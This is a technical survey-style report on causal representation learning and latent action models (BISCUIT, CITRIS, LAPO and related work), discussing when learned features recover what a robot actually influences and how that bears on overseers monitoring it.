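One of the tests by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues resembles the strapped boxes, because a taxi can move without its passenger, but the passenger can move only by riding in the taxi. Their method separated the factors better than the methods they compared it with, although they note that perfect separation may be impossible in this test.

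In their hardest test, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. They matched each learned feature with a true factor and measured how much of the factor's variation it explained. The average was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Other features explained up to 0.25 of the same factor on average, where 0 would be ideal. Part of the shortfall is expected because the factors included the door's position, which the agent could not change. Removing the part of the training that compares actions with doing nothing lowered the match only to 0.51, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Removing the part that predicts the next state lowered it to 0.20. In this test, comparing actions with doing nothing therefore added little to the separation, most of which came from other parts of the training.

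## Recovering causal variables from the effects of actions

When the reward for selective features failed to rule them out, the sum and the difference of a robot's position and its arm's height were mistaken for true factors. A proof that such mixed features cannot fit the data would be a stronger safeguard than the reward. Researchers call the property to be proved identifiability, which means that under stated assumptions and with unlimited data, only the true variables fit, up to harmless relabelling such as a change of order or scale. Researchers in causal representation learning look for such proofs and for ways to apply them to images. In this field, causal variables are the quantities that produce the image and affect what happens next, such as the angle of a door.

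### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a camera films the warehouse robot, but nobody records the robot's commands. Across the images, position and height vary independently, each with a bell-shaped distribution of the same width. Their sum and difference then also vary independently with bell-shaped distributions. A decoder can produce the images from either pair, so the images alone give no reason to prefer one.

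Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is not limited to bell-shaped distributions. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, infinitely many functions $f$ mix them completely, so that every mixed feature depends on every true factor, while $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. One way to build such a function is

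$$f(z) = g^{-1}\big(R\, g(z)\big),$$

where $g$ stretches each factor until its distribution is bell-shaped, $R$ rotates the result, and $g^{-1}$ undoes the stretching.

The theorem covers independent factors. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that causal variables also can't be learned from pixels by observation alone. They prove that pairs of images from before and after random, unknown interventions can be enough.

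Real images might still have structure that lets a method find the true factors without any record of actions. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

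### An on-off switch for every variable

A log of actions supplies some of the missing evidence. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, prove that it can identify the variables even if nobody knows which ones each action affected. They assume that at every step the agent either interacts with a variable or does not. For $K$ variables $C_1, \ldots, C_K$ and a recorded action $R$,

$$P(C^t \mid C^{t-1}, R^t) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(C^t_i \mid C^{t-1}, I^t_i), \qquad I^t_i = f_i(R^t, C^{t-1}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

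Each $I_i$ is a hidden switch. The variable follows its usual rule when the switch is off and a second rule when it is on. Whether the switch is on can depend on the state, as an arm's influence on a box does.

To see why this helps, suppose "roll" moves the robot by one unit on average and "raise" lifts its arm by one unit, with equal random noise in both. The table shows the average change in each feature:

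| Command | Position | Height | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roll | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A switch has two settings, so a variable controlled by one switch can have only two average changes. Position and height each pass this test, but their difference fails because it has three. The only rotations of position and height that pass are those that swap the two or reverse their direction, and these are harmless.

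The "wait" command is essential. If the robot always rolls or raises, the sum always grows by 1 and the difference changes by either 1 or −1, so both muddled features pass. The theorem therefore requires distinct interaction patterns, meaning that no variable's switch can be predicted from another's. A log without "wait" fails this requirement because the height switch is on exactly when the position switch is off.

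This condition also determines how many actions are necessary. With five actions, a switch can have $2^5 = 32$ patterns of on and off. Two of these never change, and the other 30 form 15 pairs of opposites. Only one pattern from each pair is usable, so five actions can distinguish up to 15 variables, while four can distinguish only seven. In general, $\lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2$ actions can be enough for $K$ variables, so ten variables can need as few as five. Earlier methods for similar data needed $2K + 1$, or 21 for ten variables. But so few actions are enough only if most of them affect several variables at once. If each action affects a single variable, ten variables need ten actions.

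The low number also assumes that the switches don't depend on the state. If they do, the patterns must be distinct in every state. A robot that has to drive to a light switch before flipping it violates this requirement, because no single command affects the light when the robot is at the far end of the aisle. A variable that the agent never affects, such as the cloud cover, violates it in every state.

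### Three muddled features that still fit

Distinct patterns are not enough for three or more variables. Suppose a robot has three commands, each of which adds one unit to its position $P$, its arm's height $H$ or its camera's angle $T$. It never waits. The patterns are distinct, but these features fit the data just as well as the true variables:

| Command | $P - 2H - 2T$ | $H - 2P - 2T$ | $T - 2P - 2H$ |
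|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Raise | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Turn | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Each feature changes by one of only two amounts, so a binary variable can describe the change. If the noise in the three true variables is independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the noise in these mixtures is also independent.

To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the effect of an interaction to vary enough. Lippe and colleagues compare how probable each value of a variable is with its switch on and off:

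$$\Delta_i = \log P(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}, I_i^t = 1) - \log P(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}, I_i^t = 0).$$

One sufficient condition is that $\Delta_i$ curves as the variable's value changes, as it does when an interaction widens a bell-shaped distribution. The other is that the effect depends on the previous state differently for each variable. A collision usually meets the second condition because its effect depends on how the object was already moving. A command that always adds one unit, with the same noise, meets neither condition.

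The theorem also assumes that each image shows every variable, that no hidden common cause links them, and that they don't affect one another within a single time step.

### Training, and a kitchen with an egg

BISCUIT is also the name of the learning method. It trains a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over the encoding $z$ instead of a single value. The loss is

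$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x^t \mid z^t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z^t \mid x^t)\,\|\,p(z^t \mid z^{t-1}, R^t)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image $x^t$. The second measures how far the encoder's output is from a prediction based on the previous encoding and the action. For each number in the encoding, one small network computes the switch's setting, and another uses that setting and the previous encoding to predict the number's next value. Information about the action can reach the second network only through the switch, which has two settings, so predictions are poor for a feature that needs three. Training with a hard switch worked badly, so Lippe and colleagues started with a gradual one and sharpened it during training. For complex images, they first trained an ordinary autoencoder and then a second, reversible network that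 rearranges the autoencoder's encoding into separate variables.

The tests used three kinds of simulated environment. In the simplest, an arm touched coloured tiles, and each tile it touched changed a hidden variable. In the second, a three-fingered robot pushed a cube. In the third, an agent in a kitchen moved a plate and an egg, opened a cabinet and operated appliances. Each score measures how much of a true variable's variation a learned feature explains. Ideally, the feature matched to that variable scores 1 and the best of the other features scores 0.

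| Test | BISCUIT, matched feature | BISCUIT, other features | Best rival, matched feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles, 6 variables | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Tiles, 9 variables | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Fingers and cube | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Kitchen | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

On the tiles, BISCUIT matched the true variables just as well with only the minimum number of distinct actions, four for six variables and five for nine. The researchers also tried to recover which variables affect which, an important step towards tracing indirect influence. In the two systems they show, the graph of these effects was correct for the nine-variable system and had one error for the six-variable system.

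The comparison on the cube was less even, because BISCUIT trained its autoencoder separately and so avoided the rivals' failure to redraw the cube and the fingers. BISCUIT's score also doesn't reflect two weaknesses. First, the same contacts change the cube's position, rotation and velocity, so Lippe and colleagues counted these as one variable. Second, the learned switches for the fingers matched the true contacts with an F1 score of only about 50%, where 100% would mean no missed contacts and no false alarms. That is too inaccurate for an overseer who wants to know when the robot touched the cube. Contacts occurred in about 5% of frames, and most errors were switches that turned on a frame too early.

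BISCUIT separated nearly all of the kitchen's 18 variables but merged the egg with the plate, probably because the two could never overlap and the agent could hold only one at a time. The task was easier than it sounds because the log recorded each action as the location of a pixel on the object involved, which is nearly enough to identify an object that never moves. However, the kitchen violated the theorem's assumption about patterns in every state, since the agent could not start the microwave while its door was open. BISCUIT still found the microwave's variables, so the method can work even when that assumption fails.

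### Supplying the targets, or assuming few connections

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, requires a log of which variables somebody intervened on at each step, so it doesn't have to guess the switches. But it allows a variable to consist of several numbers, such as a position in three dimensions, and learns how many to use.

CITRIS is guaranteed to recover only the part of each variable that the interventions change. In the paper's example, a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same position in the other box. The method finds a variable for which box the ball is in, and puts the position inside the box into a leftover group. In rendered scenes with seven variables, the better version of CITRIS scored 0.98 for the matched features. When the researchers trained it on five object shapes and tested it on two new ones,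 it still scored 0.94.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, need only images and actions, but they assume that each variable has few direct causes. Their example has a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball. Each object's position depends on its own previous value. The robot's position also depends on the command and on the tree, which it may hit, and the ball's position also depends on the robot and the tree. A graph of these dependencies has seven arrows. If an encoder replaced the positions of the robot and the tree with their sum and difference, both features would depend on the command and on each other, and the graph would have nine arrows. Training penalises arrows, so it favours an encoder that outputs the true positions.

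This proof covers the tree, which the robot cannot move, whereas BISCUIT's theorem excludes such variables. But the proof requires the conditional distributions to vary enough with the past and the actions. It also requires that no two variables have the same set of direct causes, as Lippe and colleagues point out in the BISCUIT paper. Two boxes that push each other and respond to the same commands would break this rule.

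| Method | What the log must contain | Main condition | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | Images and actions | On-or-off interactions with distinct patterns | Each variable, up to order and rescaling |
| CITRIS | Images and the targets of every intervention | No variable's interventions are predictable from another's | The part of each variable that interventions change |
| Mechanism sparsity | Images and, where available, actions | Few direct causes, and a different set for each variable | Each variable, up to order and rescaling |

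None of the three allows variables to affect each other within a time step, though such effects are likely when the camera is slow. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that CITRIS fails to find the causal graph when they occur. Its successor, iCITRIS, allows these effects but assumes perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes.

### From a proof to a trained encoder

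An engineer needs unlimited data, correct assumptions and perfect optimisation to conclude that an encoder has found the true variables because it fits the data and only the true variables can. To use the features for oversight, people also have to recognise the variables.

The three muddled features above can be hard to rule out with limited data. They no longer fit if the robot sometimes waits, because "wait" changes each of them by zero, a third amount. But if it waits only once in every 1,000 steps, and the noise in each true variable has a standard deviation of one unit, a model that uses the muddled features loses only about 0.00017 nats of log-likelihood per step. Over a log of 10,000 steps, the data are typically about five times as probable under the true variables, an advantage that a small imperfection in training could cancel.

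Collecting more data doesn't help if it never includes certain combinations of action and object. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks could name an action from images taken before and after it. In simulated images of single objects, a standard network was right 96% of the time on familiar combinations, but only 36% on new ones. The type of object could be predicted from the network's action features 87% of the time, so the network had partly learned to guess the action from the object. On pairs of images from real kitchen videos, the best model was right 52% of the time, and 27% for types of object that were not in its training data. These scores measure how well networks name actions, not how well they recover causal variables, but any method could learn the same shortcut from a log in which each object always receives the same action.

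The best evidence on the next two premises comes from a real optical experiment. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the five true variables behind each image. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to distinguish failures caused by real images from other failures.

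A contrastive method, which learns by comparing data from different interventions, recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was 0.89 in the simulator but only 0.29 on the real images. The correlation fell because the method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. In the real setup, the light flickers and the camera adds noise, which changes the images in ways a person would barely notice.

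CITRIS allows for noise, but its matched features scored only 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 in the simulator. Because it did almost as badly in the simulator, real-world noise cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the architecture, the training or the amount of data caused the low scores. They did not use a score that the original CITRIS experiments used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true variables. That may have put CITRIS at a disadvantage, but somebody with an unfamiliar warehouse would not have the true variables either.

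A third method, which learns without labels by comparing camera images with other sensor readings, recovered the colours but not the filter angles. The same network could read the angles from the images when the researchers trained it with labels, so the images contained the information and the network had enough capacity to extract it. Gamella and colleagues did not test BISCUIT. It scores much better in simulation than these methods did on the light tunnel, but CITRIS had also scored much better in simulation.

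Even a perfect result might not give people the variables they have in mind. The theorems allow the learned variables to appear in any order and with any reversible rescaling, so someone still has to work out which one represents the door. Lippe and colleagues suggest labelling a few interactions for this. More fundamentally, as Cohen points out, the usual frameworks for causal modelling give no guidance on which variables to choose. A safety inspector may care whether an aisle is passable, which depends on the positions of many boxes and need not correspond to any single learned variable.

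Separate variables can also suggest combinations that can't occur in the world. In Cohen's example, each domino in a set can stand anywhere, but no two can occupy the same place. In the kitchen simulator, an egg in a pan cooks as soon as the stove comes on, but BISCUIT could draw a raw egg in a pan on a lit stove. This shows that it had separated the egg from the stove, but a planner or overseer who recombined such variables freely would sometimes consider impossible situations.

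### Lamps and refrigeration on one breaker

Suppose the robot can flip a circuit breaker that powers both the lamps and the refrigeration unit in a storeroom. The log contains the lamps' brightness and the compressor's speed, measured on the same scale with equal, independent bell-shaped noise. Turning the breaker off lowers each by one unit on average, so the average of their sum falls by two and the average of their difference doesn't change.

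Both descriptions fit the data equally well. In one, the robot affects two variables, and in the other, it affects their sum but not their difference. The CITRIS paper proves more generally that if interventions always affect two variables together or not at all, there are worlds in which no method can use the images and intervention targets to tell them apart. BISCUIT's theorem excludes this case by assumption, since the two switches have the same pattern.

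An overseer can still learn that the robot affects the pair, which is enough for some purposes. It is not enough if the lamps are harmless but the refrigeration protects vaccines. If an electrician later gives the lamps their own switch, turning them off will change both the sum and the difference, so the overseer will not be able to tell from these features whether the refrigeration is still running.

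A longer log from the same building would not let a method separate the lamps from the refrigeration, even with perfect training. Switching off the lamps once while the refrigeration keeps running would show that one can change without the other, and repeating this under varied conditions would give the method the evidence it needs.

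## Inferring control from video without recorded actions

The methods described so far learn from a log that pairs observations with actions. Ceiling camera footage of the warehouse robot has no such log, and neither do most internet videos of people and machines. A latent action model is meant to fill in the missing actions. It compresses the changes between two video frames into a short code, called a latent action, which is meant to match what the agent did. But the code may describe changes that the agent didn't cause.

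### Two models and a narrow code

An inverse model $g$ receives two consecutive frames and outputs the code $z$. A forward model $f$ then has to redraw the second frame from the first frame and the code:

$$z_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2.$$

The forward model isn't given the second frame, so the code has to supply whatever information about it is missing from the first. If the code could be any size, the inverse model could copy the whole second frame into it and reach zero loss. Designers therefore restrict the code, for example to a few numbers or one entry from a short list.

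Unlike an inverse model trained on recorded actions, a latent action model has to reconstruct the next video frame, including the clouds above the skylights, so encoding anything that moves unpredictably reduces its error.

Engineers mostly use these codes to train robots with few recorded actions. LAPO, a widely copied method by Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang, first trains the two models on unlabelled video. It then labels each step of the video with a code and trains a policy to predict that code from the current frame. Finally, it uses a small set of recorded actions to learn how to translate the codes into real commands.

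*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that the codes can match the true actions one to one, for a version of this loss with a finite list of actions and at least as many codes. The proof requires that different actions always have different visible results, that any two actions have some situations in common, and that the situations in which the agent takes a given action form one connected set. If the robot turns left and right only in two separate rooms, the last condition fails, and code 1 could mean "left" in one room and "right" in the other.

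The proof also requires that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame. Drifting clouds or a passing worker usually violate this assumption, so the guarantee applies to few real warehouses.

### Why the largest change comes first

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, study what happens when other things move too. They replace both networks with linear maps and write the next frame as

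$$o_{t+1} = o_t + q_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the change the agent caused and $\varepsilon_t$ is every other change. If neither change is correlated with the current frame, the loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (q_t + \varepsilon_t) - P(q_t + \varepsilon_t) \rVert^2.$$

The matrix $P$ can preserve only as many independent directions as there are numbers in the code. Minimising this loss is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Only the sum $q_t + \varepsilon_t$ appears in the loss, so training favours the largest change, whether or not the agent caused it.

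Suppose the robot's arm alters 100 pixels when it moves, and a plastic strip curtain in a doorway alters 400 pixels as it sways. Each pixel's change has a variance of 1, the pixels of one object change in step, and the arm and the curtain move independently. The arm then contributes a total variance of 100 and the curtain 400. If the code is a single number, the remaining error depends on which movement it stores. The last column shows the same comparison for a small curtain that alters only 25 pixels:

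| The code stores | Error with the large curtain | Error with the small curtain |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's movement | 400 | 25 |
| The curtain's movement | 100 | 100 |

With the large curtain, training makes the code record the curtain's movement and not the arm's. A code with two numbers can bring the error to zero by storing both movements, but storing their sum and difference would also bring it to zero. An overseer could not tell from the loss which number, if either, describes the robot.

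Zhang and colleagues simulated the same two ratios with an agent whose actions had eight dimensions and other movers with eight more. The code first captured whichever caused the larger changes. When that was the other movers, no code size kept them out. Independent noise in every pixel did little harm, so a grainy camera is a much smaller problem than a second robot in view. Such noise adds the same variance in every direction, which leaves the order of the directions by variance unchanged.

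The codes can also miss an agent's actions when those actions are predictable, because the forward model can predict their results from the first frame alone. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the codes held less information about the actions when the policy was more predictable. Lachapelle describes the extreme case, in which a single code can serve for everything a fully predictable agent does. If a robot blocks the fire door every time it passes, the codes might therefore contain no information about the blocking, which would be easier to detect if it happened only occasionally.

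### Background videos and a few action labels

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested LAPO on four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk while videos played in the background, the camera shook and the body changed colour. Each task had 5,000 recordings of an expert. A score of 1 means the final policy performed as well as an imitator trained on all the recorded actions.

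LAPO worked well without distractors once Nikulin and colleagues stopped forcing its codes into a short list, but with distractors it did worse than imitating the few labelled recordings. The researchers then made several changes that together improved the codes eightfold, measured by how well a linear probe could predict the true actions from them. Comparing frames up to ten steps apart doubled the quality by itself, and widening the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers improved it another 2.5 times.

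The gain from widening the code fits the linear theory, since a wide code has room left for the actions after storing the background. But a policy that predicts such codes must also predict the background, and the policy's score only about doubled.

Action labels helped more. LAPO already needs some recorded actions for its final translation step, and Nikulin and colleagues also used them earlier, to train the codes. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. Every method in the comparison had the same labels, so the gain came from using them sooner. Labels also made narrow codes workable, since shrinking the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with labels in training and by 63% without them.

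Training with labels did not remove the background from the learned state, however. Nikulin and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the original frames from each model's encodings. It could redraw the background videos from the latent action model's encodings, whether or not that model had trained with labels. From the encodings of a multi-step inverse model trained on recorded actions, it could recover neither the background nor the body's colour. The latent action models had therefore not found a minimal endogenous state, and someone who read their encodings as a list of what the agent influences would wrongly include the background. But the inverse model predicted actions less accurately against backgrounds it had never seen.

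More video might not solve the problem. Nikulin and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Dipendra Misra and others that when background noise persists over time, learning the endogenous state from video alone can take exponentially more data than with recorded actions.

### Swapping the next frame

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove that the background of the next frame leaks into the code. They combine the linear model with the exogenous block model, in which the background evolves independently of the agent. If the code does not depend on the next background, the forward model must predict that background without information about it. Its error is then at least as large as the background's variance in the directions the code can affect. Keeping the same forward model but using an inverse model that reads the missing part directly from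 the next frame reduces the error in those directions to zero. The best possible code must therefore depend on the next background.

The proof requires a background that varies in every direction of the encoding. It establishes that some information leaks, but not how much.

Lee and colleagues tested a real model for leakage using videos of a robot arm and copies in which software had replaced the arm with a different-looking robot making the same movement. They gave the inverse model the first frame from an original video and the second frame from its altered copy, then gave the forward model the same first frame and the resulting code. If the code described only the movement, the forward model's prediction would show the original robot.

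The prediction looked like the swapped frame. Lee and colleagues measured similarity in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. Compared with ordinary predictions of each kind of video, similarity to the true next frame fell by 7.3 decibels (about 5.4 times the squared error), while similarity to the swapped frame fell by only 1.9 (about 1.5 times).

This is strong evidence that the code can contain information about the appearance of the next frame. It is weaker evidence about scenery, because the test changed only the robot's body. Robots also don't change their appearance between two frames in ordinary video, so the model may rely less on copying there.

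*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) found less copying in a different test. The researchers joined unrelated videos and checked whether their models could predict the first frame after the cut. The prediction error at least doubled, so the codes could not hold a whole new frame, though wide codes did pass on a rough version of it. The two results are compatible, since describing a new robot in the same scene takes much less information than describing a new scene. The models also differed in that Garrido and colleagues' models predicted the output of a fixed video encoder, while the model in the swap test generated pixels.

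### What each remedy brings in from outside

The loss alone does not identify the agent, so most remedies add information from another source. Lee and colleagues compared three of these remedies by training the same model from scratch on real robot videos. The third column shows the share of variation in the gripper's movement that a linear probe could not explain. The last column shows how much closer the swap-test prediction was to the swapped frame than to the true one, so a negative number is better.

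| Addition | Outside information | Movement left unexplained | Swap test, decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.42 | +0.7 |
| Predicting the action | Recorded actions | 0.12 | −4.0 |
| Exchanging codes between paired videos | The same movement with a different appearance | 0.36 | −3.2 |
| DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder | What the encoder learned from other images | 0.32 | −3.4 |

All three remedies stopped the model from reproducing the swapped frame, but only recorded actions reduced the unexplained movement to a low level. A good result in the swap test therefore doesn't mean the code describes the action well. No version recovered the gripper's rotation or its opening and closing better than a constant guess.

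In the paired method, the model infers a code from one video and uses it to predict the next frame of the other, so only changes common to both videos are useful. The code would still include the motion of a conveyor belt that ran identically in both. The pretrained encoder helps because it responds less to background changes, which leaves fewer of them to encode. It might also respond weakly to a background change that matters, such as a slow leak on the warehouse floor.

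Segmentation brings in a person's knowledge of which object is the agent. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), Fechner, Adnan and colleagues draw a box around the agent in the first frame, and a pretrained model called SAM 2.1 then traces its outline through the video. The latent action model still sees the whole image, but its loss counts only errors inside the outline. On simulated bodies with moving backgrounds, similar to those of Nikulin and colleagues, they obtained these results:

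| Method | Outside information | Actions left unexplained | Policy's score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Predicting optical flow | Outlines and the estimated motion of each pixel | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Segmentation | Outlines | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Action labels | 128,000 recorded actions | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Outlines revealed the actions about as well as labels did, although the resulting policy was worse. On a second set of tasks, in which a robot arm handled objects, outlines did better than labels on both measures. The method still beat LAPO when the outlines overlapped the true ones by only about 40%. The evidence on optical flow is mixed, because Lee and colleagues found that it raised the score on one simulated running task from 0.05 to 0.18.

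The outline has a serious drawback for an overseer, because segmentation can recover the movements of the robot's body without recovering their effects on the warehouse. If the robot's arm knocks over a box, the box lies outside the outline, so the loss does not train the code to record its fall.

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial method to learn its codes without outside information. Alongside the usual prediction, a second one predicts the next frame from the code alone. The inverse model is trained to make this second prediction fail, which discourages it from copying the next frame into the code. But a code such as "the curtain swung left" doesn't help predict a frame on its own, so the penalty creates little pressure to remove it.

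Ayalew and colleagues scored leakage by transferring codes between scenes in which the agent took the same action. A score of 0 means that a code works equally well in other scenes, and 1 means that it only describes the frame it came from. In three of four simulated games, the adversarial version leaked more than the same model without the penalty, for example 0.28 against 0.05 in the survival game *Crafter*. The model without the penalty hardly used its codes, so little could leak through them. It was also much worse at planning, succeeding in 27% of attempts in *Crafter*, compared with 68% for the adversarial version. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the forward model depends on the codes. The method still needs a few video clips with recorded actions to turn codes into real commands.

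Garrido and colleagues trained on a large, varied collection of ordinary internet videos, using a frozen encoder called V-JEPA 2. Their codes captured a man walking into a room, and could transfer a man's leftward movement onto a flying ball. When they applied a walking man's code to a video of two people, only the person nearest to his position in the image began to move. So the codes describe movement at a place in the picture, relative to the camera, and another person's movement counts as an "action" as much as the robot's does. This is an advantage for a model of everything that can happen in a scene, but it doesn't help an overseer work out who did what. To control a robot with these codes, Garrido and colleagues had to train a translator on recorded actions. *GeoLAM* (2026) similarly learns its codes from human videos without action labels, then uses labelled robot demonstrations to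 train the policy.

Knowing who is acting can also help. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) examines when differences between known demonstrators are enough to identify the hidden actions. It assumes that, given the current frame, the demonstrator affects the next one only through the action. This assumption would fail if one operator always drove the robot at dawn and another at dusk, because the light would grow in the first operator's videos and fade in the second's.

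### Watching a robot without its log

Suppose the ceiling camera shows a door opening whenever the robot approaches. The robot may have sent a radio command, or a motion sensor may have opened the door for anything that came near. The footage can be identical in both cases, and a model trained on it alone would then give the door's movement the same code. A record of the radio commands would distinguish the two cases if the robot sometimes approached without sending one.

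Some actions, such as locking a hidden bolt, make no visible change to encode. This violates Lachapelle's condition that different actions have different visible results. Ayalew and colleagues met a similar problem in *Crafter*, where a blocked step counts as a movement command but changes almost nothing on the screen. An overseer who has only video should therefore not treat a "no action" code as proof that the robot did nothing.

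Even a short action log is worth considerable effort to obtain. Zhang and colleagues needed labels for only 1% of their simulated data to make the code follow the agent instead of larger movements elsewhere. But the log should come from the robot being studied. When Nikulin and colleagues trained on videos of three simulated bodies and used labels from a fourth, the result was no better than imitating the fourth body's labelled recordings alone. The overseer should also keep part of the log out of training to test the codes. Nikulin and colleagues chose their settings by checking against the true actions, and know of no way to judge the codes' quality without labels.

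If there is no log at all, the overseer can still outline the robot and use the codes as a rough description of how its body moves. This doesn't establish whether the robot caused changes outside the outline, so the overseer should not count those changes as background.

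## Indirect influence through objects, other agents and people

A warehouse robot mostly changes things outside its own body. For example, its arm pushes a box, the box blocks an aisle, and a worker takes another route. An overseer needs to know about the worker's route as well as the arm, but the robot's influence is harder to detect with each further step.

### Direct and total effect

The total effect of an action on a feature $F$ is the change it produces along all paths together. The direct effect is what remains when someone holds the features in between, $M$, at fixed values:

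$$\text{total: } P(F \mid do(a)) \text{ against } P(F \mid do(a')), \qquad \text{direct: } P(F \mid do(a), do(m)) \text{ against } P(F \mid do(a'), do(m)).$$

If an engineer bolts the box to the floor, moving the arm no longer affects whether the aisle is passable. The arm command therefore has a total effect on the aisle but no direct effect. An action can also have a direct effect but almost no total effect. Opening the door of a chilled room directly affects the temperature by letting in warmth, but the refrigeration unit works harder to remove it, so the total effect on the temperature may be close to zero, while the electricity bill rises.

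The definition of influence at the start of this report refers to the total effect. Many learning methods look only one step ahead, so they usually measure something closer to the direct effect.

### How a chain loses information

Suppose the robot leaves a corridor door open half the time and shuts it the other half. One time in ten, a passer-by reverses the robot's choice. A worker then takes the long route if the door is open and the short route if it is shut, with one exception in ten. The worker reports a leaking pipe on the short route but not on the long route, again with one exception in ten.

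The worker's route fails to match the robot's choice when exactly one of the first two links goes wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. After $n$ links, the error rate $e_n$ and the information about the action $I_n$, in bits, are

$$e_n = \frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}, \qquad I_n = 1 + e_n \log_2 e_n + (1 - e_n)\log_2(1 - e_n).$$

On average, each trial adds $I_n$ bits of evidence that the influence exists. The last column is based on ten bits, which correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

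| Feature | Error rate | Information about the action | Trials for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| Worker's route | 18% | 0.32 bits | 31 |
| Leak report | 24% | 0.20 bits | 50 |
| A tenth link | 45% | 0.008 bits | 1,200 |

These counts are for a learner that already knows the probabilities and only has to decide whether the influence is real. They are also numbers of trials, not time steps, so if the robot passes the door once every 1,000 steps, 50 trials take 50,000 steps.

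An encoder trained to store little information tends to drop the later links in a causal chain. Suppose training adds 0.3 bits to the loss for every bit the encoder stores. Storing the worker's route lowers an inverse model's loss by 0.32 bits, slightly more than the penalty, so the encoder keeps it. Storing the leak report lowers the loss by only 0.20 bits, so the encoder drops it.

Even this example is favourable, because it assumes that the encoder sees only one of these features. If the encoder also sees the door, the route adds no information about the robot's choice, since the choice affects the route only through the door. Any penalty on storage, however small, will then make the encoder drop the route. Comparing observations further apart in time helps only if something has reset the door in between. The amount of information lost also doesn't indicate the amount of harm, because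 an unreported leak can do far more damage than an open door.

### The block at the end of the pusher

In a simulated task, the agent moves a T-shaped block indirectly, by pushing it. Ivashkov and colleagues used probes to test what their world model, trained with an inverse loss, had stored about the block. They compared this model with a version that prevents collapse using a bell-shape loss, which ignores actions. Each score is the share of a feature's variation that the probe could explain.

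| Feature | Linear probe, inverse loss | Linear probe, bell-shape loss | Nonlinear probe, inverse loss | Nonlinear probe, bell-shape loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Block's position | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Block's orientation | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

With the inverse loss, the encoder represented the agent's own position almost perfectly and the block's orientation much less well. The nonlinear probe narrowed the gap, so part of the problem is that the encoder stored the orientation in a form that a linear probe couldn't fully read. Even the nonlinear probe left 12% of the variation unexplained, about nine times as much as with the bell-shape loss. An overseer who monitored these encodings would know precisely where the pusher was, but would know less about which way it had turned the block.

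Indirect features can sometimes be recovered accurately. When a robot gripper moved a cube, a linear probe explained 0.998 of the variation in the cube's position with the inverse loss and 0.975 with the bell-shape loss. This is probably because a cube in the gripper moves with it, so the cube's position also gives information about the command, whereas the pusher touches the block only some of the time.

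### Detecting when an object is within reach

Seitzer and colleagues don't leave it to an encoder to decide which objects to keep. They start from a given list of objects and estimate, for each object $j$ in each situation $s$, how much the action matters to its next state $S'_j$. Their measure, causal action influence, is

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(S'_j \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(S'_j \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

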